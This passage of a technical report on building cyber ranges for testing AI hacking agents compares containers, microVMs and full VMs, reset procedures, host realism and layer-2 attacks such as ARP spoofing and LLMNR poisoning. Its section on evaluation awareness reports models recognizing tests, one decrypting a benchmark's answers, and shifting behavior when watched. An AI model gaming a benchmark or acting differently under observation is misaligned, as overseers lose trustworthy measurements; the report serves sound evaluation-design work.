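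That design suits a class better than an AI evaluation. Students who connect to a container are logged in as root, the Linux administrator, so they don't need to gain higher privileges. The platform's interface doesn't show which VMs have containers. Rebooting a VM stops its containers, and users of KYPO CRP are told not to reboot them. An AI agent may not follow that rule, so the evaluator should set the containers to restart with the VM.

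Published AI evaluations have so far tended to use only containers, as Liu and colleagues do for their target hosts, or only full VMs, as Happe and Cito do. A team could combine the two by putting GOAD behind a set of containerized web applications, so that an agent has to break into a Linux service before it can reach the Windows domain.

### A company with 20 hosts

One exercise in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* shows what such a company might look like, with about 20 hosts on seven network segments, a Windows domain with 22 user accounts, and a Linux mail system. The example below has only three segments, for public services, internal servers and office machines, with five Windows hosts and 15 Linux ones.

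| Host | Substrate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main domain controller | Full VM | Active Directory doesn't run in containers |
| Backup domain controller | Full VM | Same, and it lets the range include copying of accounts between controllers |
| Windows file server | Full VM | Must belong to the domain |
| Windows database server | Full VM | Its service account is a target for Kerberoasting |
| Employee workstation | Full VM | Needs a desktop and stored logins |
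| Firewall between segments | Full VM | An agent may attack the firewall itself |
| Old Linux file server | Full VM | The scenario includes a kernel flaw, so it needs its own old kernel |
| Software build server | Full VM | Runs containers itself and needs deep control of its kernel |
| Public website | Container | Attackers reach it through the web application |
| Customer portal | Container | Same |
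| Webmail | Container | Same |
| Mail server | Container | Agents mainly want its messages and passwords |
| Portal database | Container | Agents reach it over the network with stolen passwords |
| Internal wiki | Container | Holds documents that lead to other hosts |
| Code server | Container | Holds source code and forgotten passwords |
| Help-desk system | Container | Holds messages about users and machines |
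| Log server | Container | Collects records over the network |
| Printer control page | Container | Background |
| Staff notice board | Container | Background |
| Unused test website | Container | Background |

Eight hosts are full VMs and 12 are containers. The containers run inside three additional Linux VMs, one per segment, so the range has 11 VMs instead of 20. The build server could also run in a microVM, as could the old file server if its kernel can boot in one, but the team would then have a third kind of machine to maintain.

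The memory saving depends on how the evaluator sizes the machines. If a Linux VM needs half a gigabyte for its own system, on top of what its service uses, replacing 12 service VMs with three container hosts removes nine Linux systems and saves 4.5 GB. That is modest compared with the Windows machines, which need about 20 GB at the 4 GB each that Palmer and Chen give a domain controller. But evaluators often give every VM a generous fixed amount. At 4 GB each, 12 service VMs would reserve 48 GB. Containers on one host share its memory, so three hosts with 8 GB each would probably be enough, halving the reservation.

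The case for mixing containers with VMs gets stronger as the network grows. If the company had 100 more background hosts, full VMs would need another 50 GB for their operating systems alone, while containers would need almost none. For 20 hosts, the bigger saving may be in labor, because developers already publish container images for most common web applications and databases, and the Vulhub project collects ready-made containers with known vulnerabilities. The builder can then spend more time on the Windows machines and on the story that connects the hosts.

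This partly answers the objection that a mixed range means maintaining two systems, but not the objection that evaluators can't predict what agents will try. In the example, an agent might take over the wiki and try a kernel exploit there. The exploit would target the container host's kernel, and if it succeeded, the agent would gain control of every other container on that segment. The evaluator should record such an attempt separately, move the wiki to its own VM in the next version of the range, and account for that change when comparing scores between versions.

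### When several hosts share an address

Containers behind one VM's address look like one machine from outside. In the example, six containers run on the internal server segment. With Docker's default setup, an agent that scans the segment finds a single host with mail, wiki, database and code services open on it. The agent may reasonably conclude that breaking into that host would give it access to all of them. On the company's real network, the services would run on six machines, and the agent would have to choose which to attack first.

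Outgoing traffic has the same problem. When the wiki and the help-desk system check passwords with the domain controller, both requests come from the container host's address. A defender reading the domain controller's log couldn't tell which service an intruder was using, and blocking the address would cut off both.

Containers on the same Docker network can also bypass the range's firewall, as can containers in the same Kata pod, so the example has a container host for each segment. Macvlan addresses solve the remaining problem by making each container appear as a separate machine. By design, however, the VM that runs the containers can't reach them through its own address, so scripts that check their health have to run somewhere else.

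### Resetting both kinds of machine

Happe and Cito advise rebuilding GOAD after every run because their agent makes destructive changes. They ran each of five model configurations six times, for up to two hours per run. Thirty rebuilds of two to three hours each would take 60 to 90 hours, compared with at most 60 hours of testing. Restoring snapshots is much faster, and Ludus can snapshot a whole range with one command. However, the restored machines' states must be consistent with one another.

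Every Windows computer in a domain has its own account and, by default, changes that account's password every 30 days, according to ESX Virtualization, a system administrator's blog. This causes trouble if an evaluator snapshots a workstation and restores only that workstation after its password has changed. The workstation then has the old password while the domain controller has the new one, so domain logins on the workstation fail. Microsoft's *Resolving Issues After Applying Hyper-V Snapshot* describes this happening to a developer who restored a month-old snapshot. Resetting the computer's password fixed the problem.

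GOAD includes a script for the same repair, `fix_trust.yml`, which resets the servers' passwords. The lab's *More Commands* page recommends running it if restoring a snapshot breaks the relationship between servers. Evaluators can also prevent the problem with a Windows policy, described in Virtualization Howto's *Prevent Domain Trust Relationship Failed with Snapshots in a Lab* (2020), that makes domain controllers refuse the computers' monthly password changes. The computers then keep their original passwords, so snapshots of different ages still match. This makes the range slightly less realistic, but an agent is unlikely to depend on those changes.

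Restoring VMs with their memory also causes clock problems, because Kerberos, the domain's login system, requires the clocks to agree. Containers use their host's clock. If the evaluator restores Windows VMs with last week's date and starts containers on a host with today's date, a containerized service that uses Kerberos can't log in to the domain. The simplest solution is to save the VMs while they are shut down, so that they read the current time when they boot. Booting takes a few minutes longer than resuming from memory, which hardly matters for runs that last hours.

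Containers can also keep data that the evaluator meant to erase. Docker stores databases and uploaded files in volumes, which can survive when the container is deleted and recreated. If an agent uploads a malicious script to the wiki, the next agent may find and use it. Recreating containers can also leave old accounts in Active Directory. If a new container joins a Linux service to the domain each time it starts, every run will leave behind an abandoned account unless the evaluator also restores the domain controller. Microsoft gives this mismatch between short-lived containers and persistent domain accounts as its reason for keeping Windows containers out of domains.

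If the containers run inside VMs, the evaluator can avoid both problems by restoring the container hosts along with everything else:

1. Copy the logs out of the range.
2. Shut down every VM and restore all of them, including the container hosts, to snapshots from the same moment.
3. Start the domain controllers and wait until they answer DNS queries and accept logins.
4. Start the other Windows machines and the Linux VMs, and compare their clocks.
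5. Start the containers, databases before the applications that use them.
6. Log in to the workstation with an ordinary domain account, then log in to the wiki with the same account.

The last step tests the connection between the containers and the Windows virtual machines. An evaluator who checks only that every host responds on the network could miss a wiki that no longer accepts domain passwords.

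## Does each host behave like a real machine once an intruder is on it?

An agent that has just broken into a host usually starts by listing the running programs, checking who else is logged in, reading configuration files and searching for a way to become administrator. On a range without a planted route, such as Zero Energy, any of these steps could reveal the way forward, so anything missing from the host removes a possible route. A container and a full VM can serve the same web page but differ greatly once the agent is inside.

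### The kernel and its modules

Kata pods, Firecracker microVMs and full VMs each have their own kernel, but a kernel with the same version number as a real machine's may still lack some of its parts. Much of Linux comes as modules, which are pieces of code, such as drivers and network protocols, that the kernel loads when it needs them. Some rootkits, which hide an intruder's files and processes, are modules. Some flaws are also in modules, including one made public in 2017 that let an ordinary user become administrator. It was in DCCP, a little-used network protocol. Many Linux distributions included DCCP as a module, and the kernel loaded it as soon as any program asked for a DCCP connection. On a host with a vulnerable kernel but no module files, an exploit for this flaw would fail at the first step.

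An agent in an ordinary container can't load a kernel module unless the container is privileged. A privileged container in a Kata pod can load one without affecting other hosts, but the pod's kernel comes from the Kata installation, and an ordinary container image doesn't include modules built for that kernel.

With Firecracker, the builder has to supply the kernel modules separately. The iximiuz Labs tutorial *Hands-On Firecracker* keeps the modules directory from the kernel build so the guest can use it later. Other recipes leave modules out on purpose. The startup command in pkg.go.dev's *Firecracker RootFS and Kernel* (2022) includes the `nomodules` option, evidently to stop the guest from loading any.

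A range that has to last for years can also outlive Firecracker's support for its guest kernel. Under its kernel policy, the project supports at least two guest kernel versions at a time. When it adds a third, it drops the oldest in a later release, once that version has had at least two years of support. An evaluator who wants to keep an old guest kernel may therefore have to keep an old version of Firecracker too, along with any security flaws in it.

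A full VM installed from a distribution's own disc has a matching kernel and modules from the start, whether or not it is nested.

### What else is running

On most Linux servers, the first process is systemd (`/sbin/init`), which starts the login service, the scheduler, the system log and the applications, and restarts them if they crash. A newly installed Ubuntu server typically has more than 100 processes, many of them belonging to the kernel. In a container made from the standard image for nginx, a popular web server, the first process is nginx, and the only others are its workers.

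Google Cloud's instructions for microVM pods use unmodified nginx and Apache web server images. An evaluator who follows them gets a host with its own kernel but the same few processes as an ordinary container. If an agent breaks into this host through a web application, it won't find a scheduler. That rules out a common way to gain administrator rights, which is to edit a script that a scheduled job runs as administrator. No other service is running under an account worth stealing. The agent also can't delete its requests from the web log, because the nginx image sends its log to the container's output instead of a file.

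Thin images can also make an attack easier. Containers run their programs as administrator unless the image or the evaluator specifies another account. An agent that takes over such a program has administrator rights immediately, whereas on a well-run server it would still have to find a way to get them.

These problems come from the image, so changing the VMM doesn't fix them. According to its documentation, Firecracker requires only that the guest's disk contain an init system, which could be systemd or a ten-line script that launches nginx. LXC containers, by contrast, run a full system on a shared kernel.

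| | Image with one application | Image of a full Linux system |
|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel | Docker container | LXC container |
| Own kernel | Kata pod, or a microVM made from a container image | MicroVM with a server's disk, or a full VM |

### Making a microVM behave like a server

For real work, iximiuz Labs recommends a fairly complete root disk with an init system such as systemd, logging, network tools and the application. A range needs somewhat more, because an intruder examines parts of the machine that its normal users ignore. Starting from an empty disk image, the evaluator would:

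1. Install the distribution's base system, then add SSH, a scheduler, logging and the application.
2. Copy the modules that match the guest kernel into `/lib/modules`.
3. Give each host its own writable copy of the disk.
4. Run a program on the server that starts the microVM again, from the same disk, whenever the guest shuts down.
5. Install the security software that the company would use, and check that the guest kernel has the features it needs.
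6. Add a history, including user accounts, scheduled jobs, past commands and several weeks of logs.

Without the last step, almost every file on the host would date from the day the evaluator built the host. The finished system also needs more memory than a single application does. HashiCorp's *Firecracker task Driver*, a plugin for the cluster scheduler Nomad, gives a microVM 512 MB by default, four times Firecracker's own default.

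Kata users can do part of this by putting a full Linux system in a container image and running systemd as its first program. They then lose Kata's main convenience, which is using published images unmodified.

People are harder to add than programs. A logged-in employee leaves passwords in memory, opens connections to other servers and may notice strange behavior, and no substrate provides any of this. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a range with a simulated user on every client machine, each following a set policy. It compares 134 episodes, some with the simulated users and some without, to learn how ordinary activity affects agents that defend the network. Evaluators could make the same comparison with attacking agents on any substrate with a full Linux or Windows system.

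### After a reboot

An intruder who wants to keep access might plant a systemd service, a scheduled job or a new SSH key. In a container without systemd, the planted service never starts. In Kubernetes, a replacement container starts from its image, so the SSH key disappears unless the evaluator has put the key's directory on persistent storage. Kata pods work the same way. If an agent's planted program is gone after a restart, the cause may be Kubernetes rather than a mistake by the agent.

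A Firecracker microVM can have a persistent disk, but HashiCorp's default options make the guest kernel mount the root disk read-only. Ordinary Linux servers often start this way too, and systemd makes the disk writable a moment later. A minimal init script may never do so, in which case the agent can't save anything there.

The same options make the guest reboot one second after a kernel crash, which failed kernel exploits often cause. A company's server might be back within a few minutes, but one failed exploit can remove a microVM from the range unless the evaluator has arranged for it to restart. Full VMs reboot normally, though more slowly when nested.

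### What a defender can record

The Linux kernel has an audit system that can record security events, such as every program that runs or every attempt to open a particular file. It passes the records to a program called auditd, which writes them to a log. Many commercial endpoint sensors collect similar data by attaching small programs to the kernel.

Linux has one audit system per kernel, so 20 containers on a server share a single log outside all of them. A real intruder with administrator rights could often find the log, stop auditd or erase the records, but an agent inside a container can't. The test would therefore show whether the agent leaves evidence, but not whether it can remove that evidence.

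In a microVM with a full Linux system, auditd runs inside the guest, where the agent can interfere with it. A guest kernel stripped down for fast starts may also lack the audit system or other features that sensors need. In a Kata pod, the evaluator can add the sensor as a second, privileged container, because containers in one pod share a kernel. Full VMs accept ordinary security software, including the Windows products that most companies use, but nesting may still prevent a Windows guest from running Credential Guard.

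### Firmware and hardware

Intruders can alter firmware to keep their access even after the operating system is reinstalled, and defenders use firmware to check that nobody has altered the startup files. A full VM can have emulated UEFI firmware, Secure Boot and a TPM, the chip where many laptops store their disk encryption key. Firecracker has no firmware to attack. A Kata pod's VMM may provide firmware, but the pod starts from a kernel and image stored outside it, so changing the firmware wouldn't help an intruder keep access.

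Even a full VM lacks a real machine's physical parts. Many servers have a separate management controller, a small computer that can restart the server or reinstall its software. Intruders have exploited flaws in these controllers. To include one in the range, an evaluator would have to emulate it as another host or connect a real device.

### What gives the substrate away

Hardware descriptions also show an agent what it is running on. Google Cloud suggests that customers run `cat /sys/class/dmi/id/product_name` to confirm that a pod is in a microVM, in which case the command prints `cloud-hypervisor`. On a physical server, the same file would normally contain the manufacturer's model name.

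| Host | Typical product name |
|---|---|
| Docker container | The product name of the server it runs on |
| Google microVM pod | `cloud-hypervisor` |
| Firecracker microVM | Usually none |
| Full VM on QEMU | `Standard PC (Q35 + ICH9, 2009)` |
| Ordinary Amazon EC2 machine | The machine type, such as `m8i.large` |
| Ordinary Google Cloud machine | `Google Compute Engine` |
| Company server on Hyper-V | `Virtual Machine` |

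QEMU lets the evaluator replace the hardware name that a full VM reports with any text, so the VM can pass for a Dell server, at least in the file that holds that name. Google Cloud warns that information from inside a sandbox is untrustworthy. Docker leaves other signs, such as a file named `.dockerenv` and a default host name of random letters and digits.

The last three rows describe machines that real companies use. Most company servers are now virtual machines or containers, so an intruder learns very little from finding signs of virtualization. Even less common sandboxes such as gVisor have ordinary uses. Google Cloud recommends it for web front ends, proxies and services that run customers' code. Google Cloud's gVisor pods block raw sockets by default, and the traffic recorder `tcpdump` needs them. If `tcpdump` fails on a company's public website, the cause may therefore be a normal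 production setting.

Traces of virtualization are believable only when they fit the machine and company being simulated. An employee's laptop shouldn't report `cloud-hypervisor`, and a company that supposedly bought its servers over ten years shouldn't have 20 identical machines. I think avoiding these contradictions matters more than hiding virtualization altogether.

### Do agents notice that they are in a test?

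Honeypots are decoy hosts that defenders use to attract and study intruders. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes several ways to recognize one. Its network responses may not match the system it imitates, its timing may be wrong, or commands may appear to succeed without creating files or sending traffic. Decoys that use a language model to generate responses are especially prone to this because no kernel runs the commands. Every substrate compared here does run commands. But if a range has no internet access, an agent can still notice that traffic is missing when it tries to contact a server that it controls.

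Agents can use such clues when somebody points them out. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent identified 97% of open-source honeypots with a list of clues and 19% without it. Some attack agents also skip hosts they suspect. Such an agent might avoid a wiki with two processes and no logs, which would lower its score in the range even if caution were the right choice on a real network.

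In AI cyber tests, though, the prompt often describes the environment as a simulation, so the model doesn't have to work out whether the host is real. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. The prompts had described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

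The three models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but decided it was still in a simulation, because it didn't recognize the certificate authorities securing its connections and the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Both clues were features of the real internet, and neither involved the kernel or virtual hardware. An internal test model concluded that a host was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three incidents, but they show that a model can firmly hold a wrong belief that affects what it does.

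UK AISI's July exercise is harder to interpret because AISI couldn't determine when its agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional. It called its findings so far "a mixed picture".

Whether a host seems real can depend more on cues in the scenario than on the underlying virtualization. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, a 2026 study of agents running a simulated space habitat, early agents noticed placeholder names and recognized the simulator from its sensor names. The researchers replaced the names and made the clock advance with each command. In the 672 episodes that followed, no agent claimed in its reports to be in a simulation, though the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove what the agents believed. In a cyber range, changing GOAD's names and checking the clocks after a restore would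 serve the same purpose.

### When awareness changes behavior

Most of the research on this question concerns safety tests, which check whether a model will behave well. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, identified activity inside models related to awareness of being tested and studied how it affected compliance with harmful requests. They warn that a model may comply more readily if there seem to be no real consequences. In an attack range, this could raise the score. A perfectly convincing range could lower the score if a model like Anthropic's internal one mistook the network for a real one and stopped. The score would then reflect the model's willingness to attack as well as its skill.

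Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use without any sign of it in their output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, simple classifiers could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, argues that different benchmarks measure different forms of awareness, so a high score on one is weak evidence about behavior in a cyber range.

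Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect its behavior less than telling it what the test measures. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's correct purpose and telling them an incorrect one moved their results substantially in opposite directions.

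*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that added one sentence describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behavior. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the earlier Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. Despite the apparent conflict, the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, since the sentence mentioned what the benchmark measured. The experiment covered one environment and took only a couple of days, but it suggests that findings about older models may not hold for new ones.

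*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. The essay criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of how those choices changed.

An agent's awareness that it is being tested can also distort measurements of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes the model recognizing a web-search benchmark and decrypting the answers. An agent that recognized GOAD could look up the solutions, whatever type of virtualization the lab used.

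None of these studies compared substrates, so they can't show whether an agent would act differently after reading `cloud-hypervisor` in a file. They give evaluators more reason to check the prompt, the names and the clock first. The differences inside the host are easier to establish. In the table, "closed" means the host can behave like the real machine, "partly closed" means it needs extra work or still has a limit, and "open" means the usual setup leaves the gap.

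| Property | Container with an application image | Kata pod with the same image | Firecracker microVM with a full Linux disk | Nested full VM | Mixed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the chosen version | Open | Partly closed: needs a configuration for each version | Partly closed: old kernels may not boot | Closed | Closed on full VMs only |
| Loadable modules | Open | Partly closed: evaluator must add them | Partly closed: evaluator must add them | Closed | Closed on full VMs only |
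| Services and scheduled jobs | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed on full VMs only |
| Logged-in users | Open | Open | Open until simulated | Open until simulated | Open until simulated |
| Persistence after a reboot | Open | Open | Partly closed: the server must restart the guest | Closed | Closed on full VMs only |
| Monitoring inside the host | Open | Partly closed: needs a sensor in the pod | Partly closed: depends on kernel options | Partly closed: some Windows protections may fail | Partly closed on full VMs only |
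| Firmware and hardware | Open | Open | Open | Partly closed: emulated firmware, no physical parts | Partly closed on full VMs only |

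## Which options carry layer-2 and broadcast traffic?

After searching one host, an intruder usually tries to attack the machines around it. Some of these attacks need only an IP connection, such as trying a stolen password on a file server. Others need a shared layer-2 segment, where a broadcast frame reaches every machine. Whether a range has such segments depends on how its machines attach to the network, and very little on their kernels. Containers can therefore share a complete layer-2 segment, which even full Windows VMs may lack.

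### What happens only on a shared segment

ARP spoofing is the most basic example. An intruder answers a broadcast ARP request with a false address. If the intruder then forwards the victim's traffic to its real destination, the connection still seems to work, and the intruder can read or change whatever the victim didn't encrypt.

DHCP, which assigns IP addresses automatically, also starts with a broadcast. A machine that has just started has neither its own IP address nor the DHCP server's, so it sends a request to the whole segment. A server replies with an offer of an address, which usually also specifies a router and DNS server to use. The machine often accepts the first offer, so an intruder who runs a second DHCP server and replies faster can name their own machine as the router or DNS server. The victim's traffic or name lookups will then go to the intruder's machine.

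Windows looks up names on the local segment with two protocols. LLMNR (Link-Local Multicast Name Resolution) sends the query to a multicast group, and the older NBT-NS (NetBIOS Name Service) broadcasts it. If an employee types `\\flieserver` instead of `\\fileserver`, DNS has no such name, so the workstation queries its neighbors. No legitimate machine replies, but if an intruder does, the workstation tries to log in to the intruder's machine with the employee's account. It sends a value computed from the password and a number the intruder chose, not the password itself. The intruder can try to crack that value offline or relay the login to a real server that doesn't require signed messages.

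This attack can give an intruder a first account. An agent that starts with network access but no login, as in Zero Energy, could try it if its machine shared a segment with Windows computers that sent such queries.

Careful administrators turn off both protocols, so a range where the attack fails may realistically represent a well-run company. But the evaluator should choose whether to turn them off as part of the scenario and record the choice, because an agent's log will look much the same whether the protocols were off or the virtual network dropped the queries.

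The range also needs machines that send this traffic. Linux containers rarely use LLMNR or NBT-NS. Hosts with fixed addresses don't send DHCP requests, and Portland State's attack network has no DHCP server. To generate more of this traffic, Game of Active Directory runs scheduled jobs that look up nonexistent names.

### Bridges, cable pairs and taps

The Linux bridge, the software switch that Proxmox uses, is the usual way to build a segment on one server. Red Hat's *Introduction to Linux interfaces for virtual networking* (2018) lists it among a dozen types of virtual network interface. Machines in a range usually attach to the bridge in one of two ways.

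Containers normally attach through a veth pair, which works like a cable with a network card at each end. One end is in the container's network namespace, and the other plugs into the bridge. Virtual machines attach through a tap, a network interface with a program at its other end. When the host's kernel sends a frame to the tap, the virtual machine monitor reads it and delivers it to the guest's virtual network card. QEMU commonly uses taps, and Majkowski's *Virtual networking 101* notes that each Firecracker instance communicates with its host through one.

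The bridge treats container and virtual machine interfaces as ordinary ports. It records hardware addresses, forwards frames and floods broadcasts in the same way for both. An evaluator can therefore connect an nginx container, a Firecracker microVM and a Windows domain controller to one bridge, and all three will receive the same ARP requests.

### Docker on one server

Docker's standard network is a bridge. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, containers on the same network can reach each other without restriction, while Docker blocks traffic from containers on other networks. Each network therefore works as a separate segment. Docker also warns that a bridge network becomes unstable with 1,000 or more containers, far more than there are on one segment of a typical range.

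ARP spoofing works on such a bridge. Aqua Security, which makes security tools for containers, warns that in a Kubernetes cluster, a malicious pod with permission to send raw packets can take over the IP address of another pod on the same server. This is useful to a range builder because it means the cheapest substrate can support a layer-2 attack that many expensive cloud networks can't.

Name lookups are less realistic. On networks that the user creates, Docker runs its own DNS service so that containers can find each other by name. A container that looks up a misspelled name normally gets an error and doesn't send a broadcast query, although the bridge would carry one.

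In a mixed range, an evaluator also has to check which bridge a container is on. Docker's default setup in a Linux VM puts containers on a private bridge inside that VM. A Windows workstation's broadcast reaches the VM's network card and stops there, so an agent that takes over the wiki container can't see or answer the workstation's queries. If the evaluator uses macvlan, or runs the wiki as an LXC container on Proxmox's bridge, the broadcast reaches the container.

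### Routed pod networks in Kubernetes

Many Kubernetes clusters have no shared segment for pods. For example, according to Tigera's *Frequently asked questions*, its widely used network add-on Calico gives each pod a /32 address, so the pod's subnet contains only the pod itself. The pod's routing table sends all traffic to a gateway at 169.254.1.1.

Suppose a pod contacts a file server in another pod. It sends an ARP request for 169.254.1.1 instead of the file server's address, because the file server isn't on its subnet. The Kubernetes server replies with its own hardware address, receives the pod's packet, and routes it to the file server by IP address. The file share works normally, but the two pods never exchange layer-2 frames.

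An agent in a Calico pod will find only the gateway in its ARP table. It can send false ARP replies, but no other pod will receive them. Tigera writes that "There's no broadcast domain for pods," and that Calico doesn't yet support multicast. Calico can also give a pod an address ending in .0 or .255, which ordinary networks often reserve, so an agent that skips those addresses when scanning could miss a host.

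Calico can also connect full VMs through the cloud software OpenStack. Tigera explains that the physical server then routes every packet by IP address, even between VMs that appear to share a network. If an evaluator put a complete Windows domain on such a network, with a real kernel in each machine and working logins, an agent still couldn't answer a broadcast name query.

Machines on an ordinary segment may be unable to reach routed pods that share their subnet. If a pod has an address from the same subnet as a Windows VM, the VM broadcasts an ARP request for it. Tigera's *L2 reachability for pods and services without BGP* notes that this request goes unanswered by default. Calico Cloud can answer on the pod's behalf, which makes the pod reachable but doesn't deliver the segment's other broadcasts to it.

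AI evaluators can switch from a bridged to a routed network just by moving a task from Docker Compose to Kubernetes. AISI recommends Docker Compose for getting started and Kubernetes for more complex environments, and METR's platform Hawk supports both. METR's *Sandbox network isolation* warns that isolation differs between them, because Docker applies its own network rules and Hawk's Kubernetes setup relies on Cilium. Cilium also normally routes pod traffic by IP address, so an ARP attack that worked under Docker Compose on a laptop may fail in every run on Kubernetes, even with the same images and prompt.

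### A second interface with Multus

Evaluators who want to stay on Kubernetes can give each pod a second network interface. A pod normally has only one besides the loopback. The add-on Multus can attach more by calling other network plugins, according to Sidero Labs, which develops an operating system for Kubernetes servers. The first interface can stay on Calico or Cilium while the second attaches to a bridge.

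CNI's *bridge plugin*, part of the standard set of Kubernetes network plugins, connects each pod to a bridge with a veth pair, creating the bridge if it doesn't exist yet. In its layer-2-only mode, the plugin assigns no IP addresses, so an evaluator can let a DHCP server in the range assign them. This makes DHCP attacks possible.

The plugin connects only pods on the same server. Kubernetes chooses a server for each pod, so it may put three hosts of a segment on one server and two on another. Both servers will have a bridge with the same name, but the two bridges won't be connected. The evaluator can either require Kubernetes to keep the whole segment on one server or connect the bridges.

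The first interface also remains in the pod. If the evaluator puts a firewall between two bridged segments, an agent may be able to bypass it by using the pods' ordinary Kubernetes addresses, so the evaluator should block traffic between range hosts on the first interface. Even then, an agent that lists its interfaces will see an extra one that has no purpose in the simulated company's network.

### Kata pods and Firecracker machines

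Kata adds a virtual machine but does not choose the network. Kubernetes first sets up the pod's network namespace as it would for an ordinary container, usually with one end of a veth pair in it. According to Kata Containers' *Networking*, Kata then creates a tap for the virtual machine and adds two rules to the kernel's traffic control system, one for each direction, that pass everything between the pod's interface and the tap.

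Broadcast frames follow the same path. If the pod's interface is on a bridge, the guest should receive the segment's ARP requests. If it is on Calico, no broadcasts reach the pod, even if it has a separate kernel. Kata Containers has deprecated "bridge" support, an older way of joining the pod's interface to the guest, because of poor performance. This doesn't prevent an evaluator from attaching Kata pods to a bridged network.

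Firecracker users must set up the network themselves, and the simplest instructions don't put guests on a shared segment. The main setup in Firecracker's network guide gives each microVM its own tap and its own /30 subnet, with two usable addresses, one for the guest and one for the server. The server translates the guest's address in traffic to the internet. An evaluator who repeats these steps for 20 hosts gets 20 segments with one guest on each.

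The guide describes the alternative under "Advanced", where the operator creates a Linux bridge, connects the taps to it, and gives the guests addresses on one subnet. The training site iximiuz Labs outlines the same design in *Multi-VM Firecracker Networking with a Linux Bridge*, in which guests can communicate directly with each other and with the server. A bridge should be the normal choice for a range.

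Fast cloning makes a shared bridge harder to use, because clones of one snapshot have the same IP and hardware addresses. The bridge sends frames for the shared hardware address to whichever clone transmitted most recently, so connections to the clones become unreliable. The Firecracker project recommends putting each clone in its own network namespace with address translation, which avoids the conflict by keeping the clones off a common segment. A range builder who wants clones on the same segment has to give each one new addresses before connecting it.

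### Settings that block frames without an error

Even with a bridge in place, an attack can fail if the container lacks the `NET_RAW` capability. Capabilities are the separate rights into which Linux divides the administrator's powers, and `NET_RAW` lets a program build its own packets or record all the traffic on an interface. Docker grants 14 capabilities by default, including `NET_RAW`, according to the monitoring company Datadog. Secure clusters often remove it. According to Tenable's *5.2.7 Minimize the admission of containers with the NET_RAW capability*, several default security profiles in OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, drop every capability.

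An agent in such a container can't forge ARP replies, even if it is nominally the administrator. It may still be able to answer name queries, because those travel as ordinary UDP messages that need no raw packets. If the agent becomes administrator in a microVM or full VM, the guest kernel lets it send raw packets, and only a filter outside the guest can stop them.

Several such filters exist, but they can block less than their names suggest. The `macspoofchk` setting in CNI's bridge plugin restricts a container to frames that carry its own hardware address. Ordinary ARP spoofing should pass this check, because the intruder's frames carry the intruder's own address and only the ARP message inside them is false. OpenStack, which the KYPO platform runs on, also checks the ARP message by default.

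| Setting | What it blocks | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Container without `NET_RAW` | ARP spoofing and recording the segment's traffic | Answering LLMNR queries |
| `macspoofchk` on a CNI bridge | Frames with another machine's hardware address, including frames from VMs or containers behind the same interface | Ordinary ARP spoofing |
| OpenStack's default port security | False ARP replies, and DHCP replies from ordinary machines | Answering name queries |
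| `portIsolation` on a CNI bridge | All direct traffic between containers, including broadcasts | Traffic through the gateway |

The first three settings leave web pages, file shares and remote logins working, so a normal connectivity test won't reveal them. To check for them, the evaluator can record traffic on every host while one host sends a broadcast, then run each planned attack by hand from the machine where the agent will start.

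### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft deliver

When every host in a range is a separate rented machine, the cloud provider's network connects them, and none of the three large providers offers an ordinary layer-2 segment. *Setting up Layer 2 Networking on Amazon EC2* (Gray, 2026) states that Amazon's virtual network doesn't natively support layer-2 communication.

*AWS Networking 101*, on the website ipSpace.net, explains that Amazon knows every machine's IP and hardware address because it assigned them. Amazon delivers each packet directly to the network card that its records list for the destination, and it doesn't flood broadcasts. A machine therefore can't take over a failed machine's IP address by sending an ARP announcement, a standard technique on physical networks. A machine that changes its own IP or hardware address usually loses its connection.

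An older article on the same site, *Packet Forwarding in Amazon VPC*, summarizes tests by Chiradeep Vittal. When one machine sent an ARP request for another, Amazon's hypervisor intercepted it and replied with the target's hardware address. The network dropped broadcasts, multicasts, and everything that wasn't IPv4. Amazon has since added IPv6, and multicast through a separate service called Transit Gateway, but *AWS Networking 101* still describes delivery within a subnet as unicast only.

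This could easily mislead an agent. Its ARP table contains a believable hardware address for each neighbor, so the network looks like a normal segment. But false ARP replies don't change where Amazon delivers packets, and the agent gets no error message.

According to *Compute instance netmasks*, Linux machines on Google Cloud get a /32 netmask by default and send all traffic to the gateway, much like Calico pods. Windows machines get the subnet's actual netmask and send ARP requests for their neighbors, and Google intercepts and answers those requests. Customers can configure Linux machines to behave like the Windows ones.

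Google Cloud sends an ARP reply even when no machine uses the requested address. If an agent's Kali machine has the larger subnet setting and the agent scans 250 addresses with ARP, nearly all will seem occupied, even if the range has only 20 hosts. Penetration testers often trust ARP scans more than other scans, because a target's firewall normally can't hide the target from an ARP scan. An agent that trusts them in the same way on Google Cloud could waste hours on machines that don't exist. ARP is the only layer-2 protocol Google Cloud supports, and *VPC networks*, from Google Cloud, states that its networks don't support broadcast or multicast addresses.

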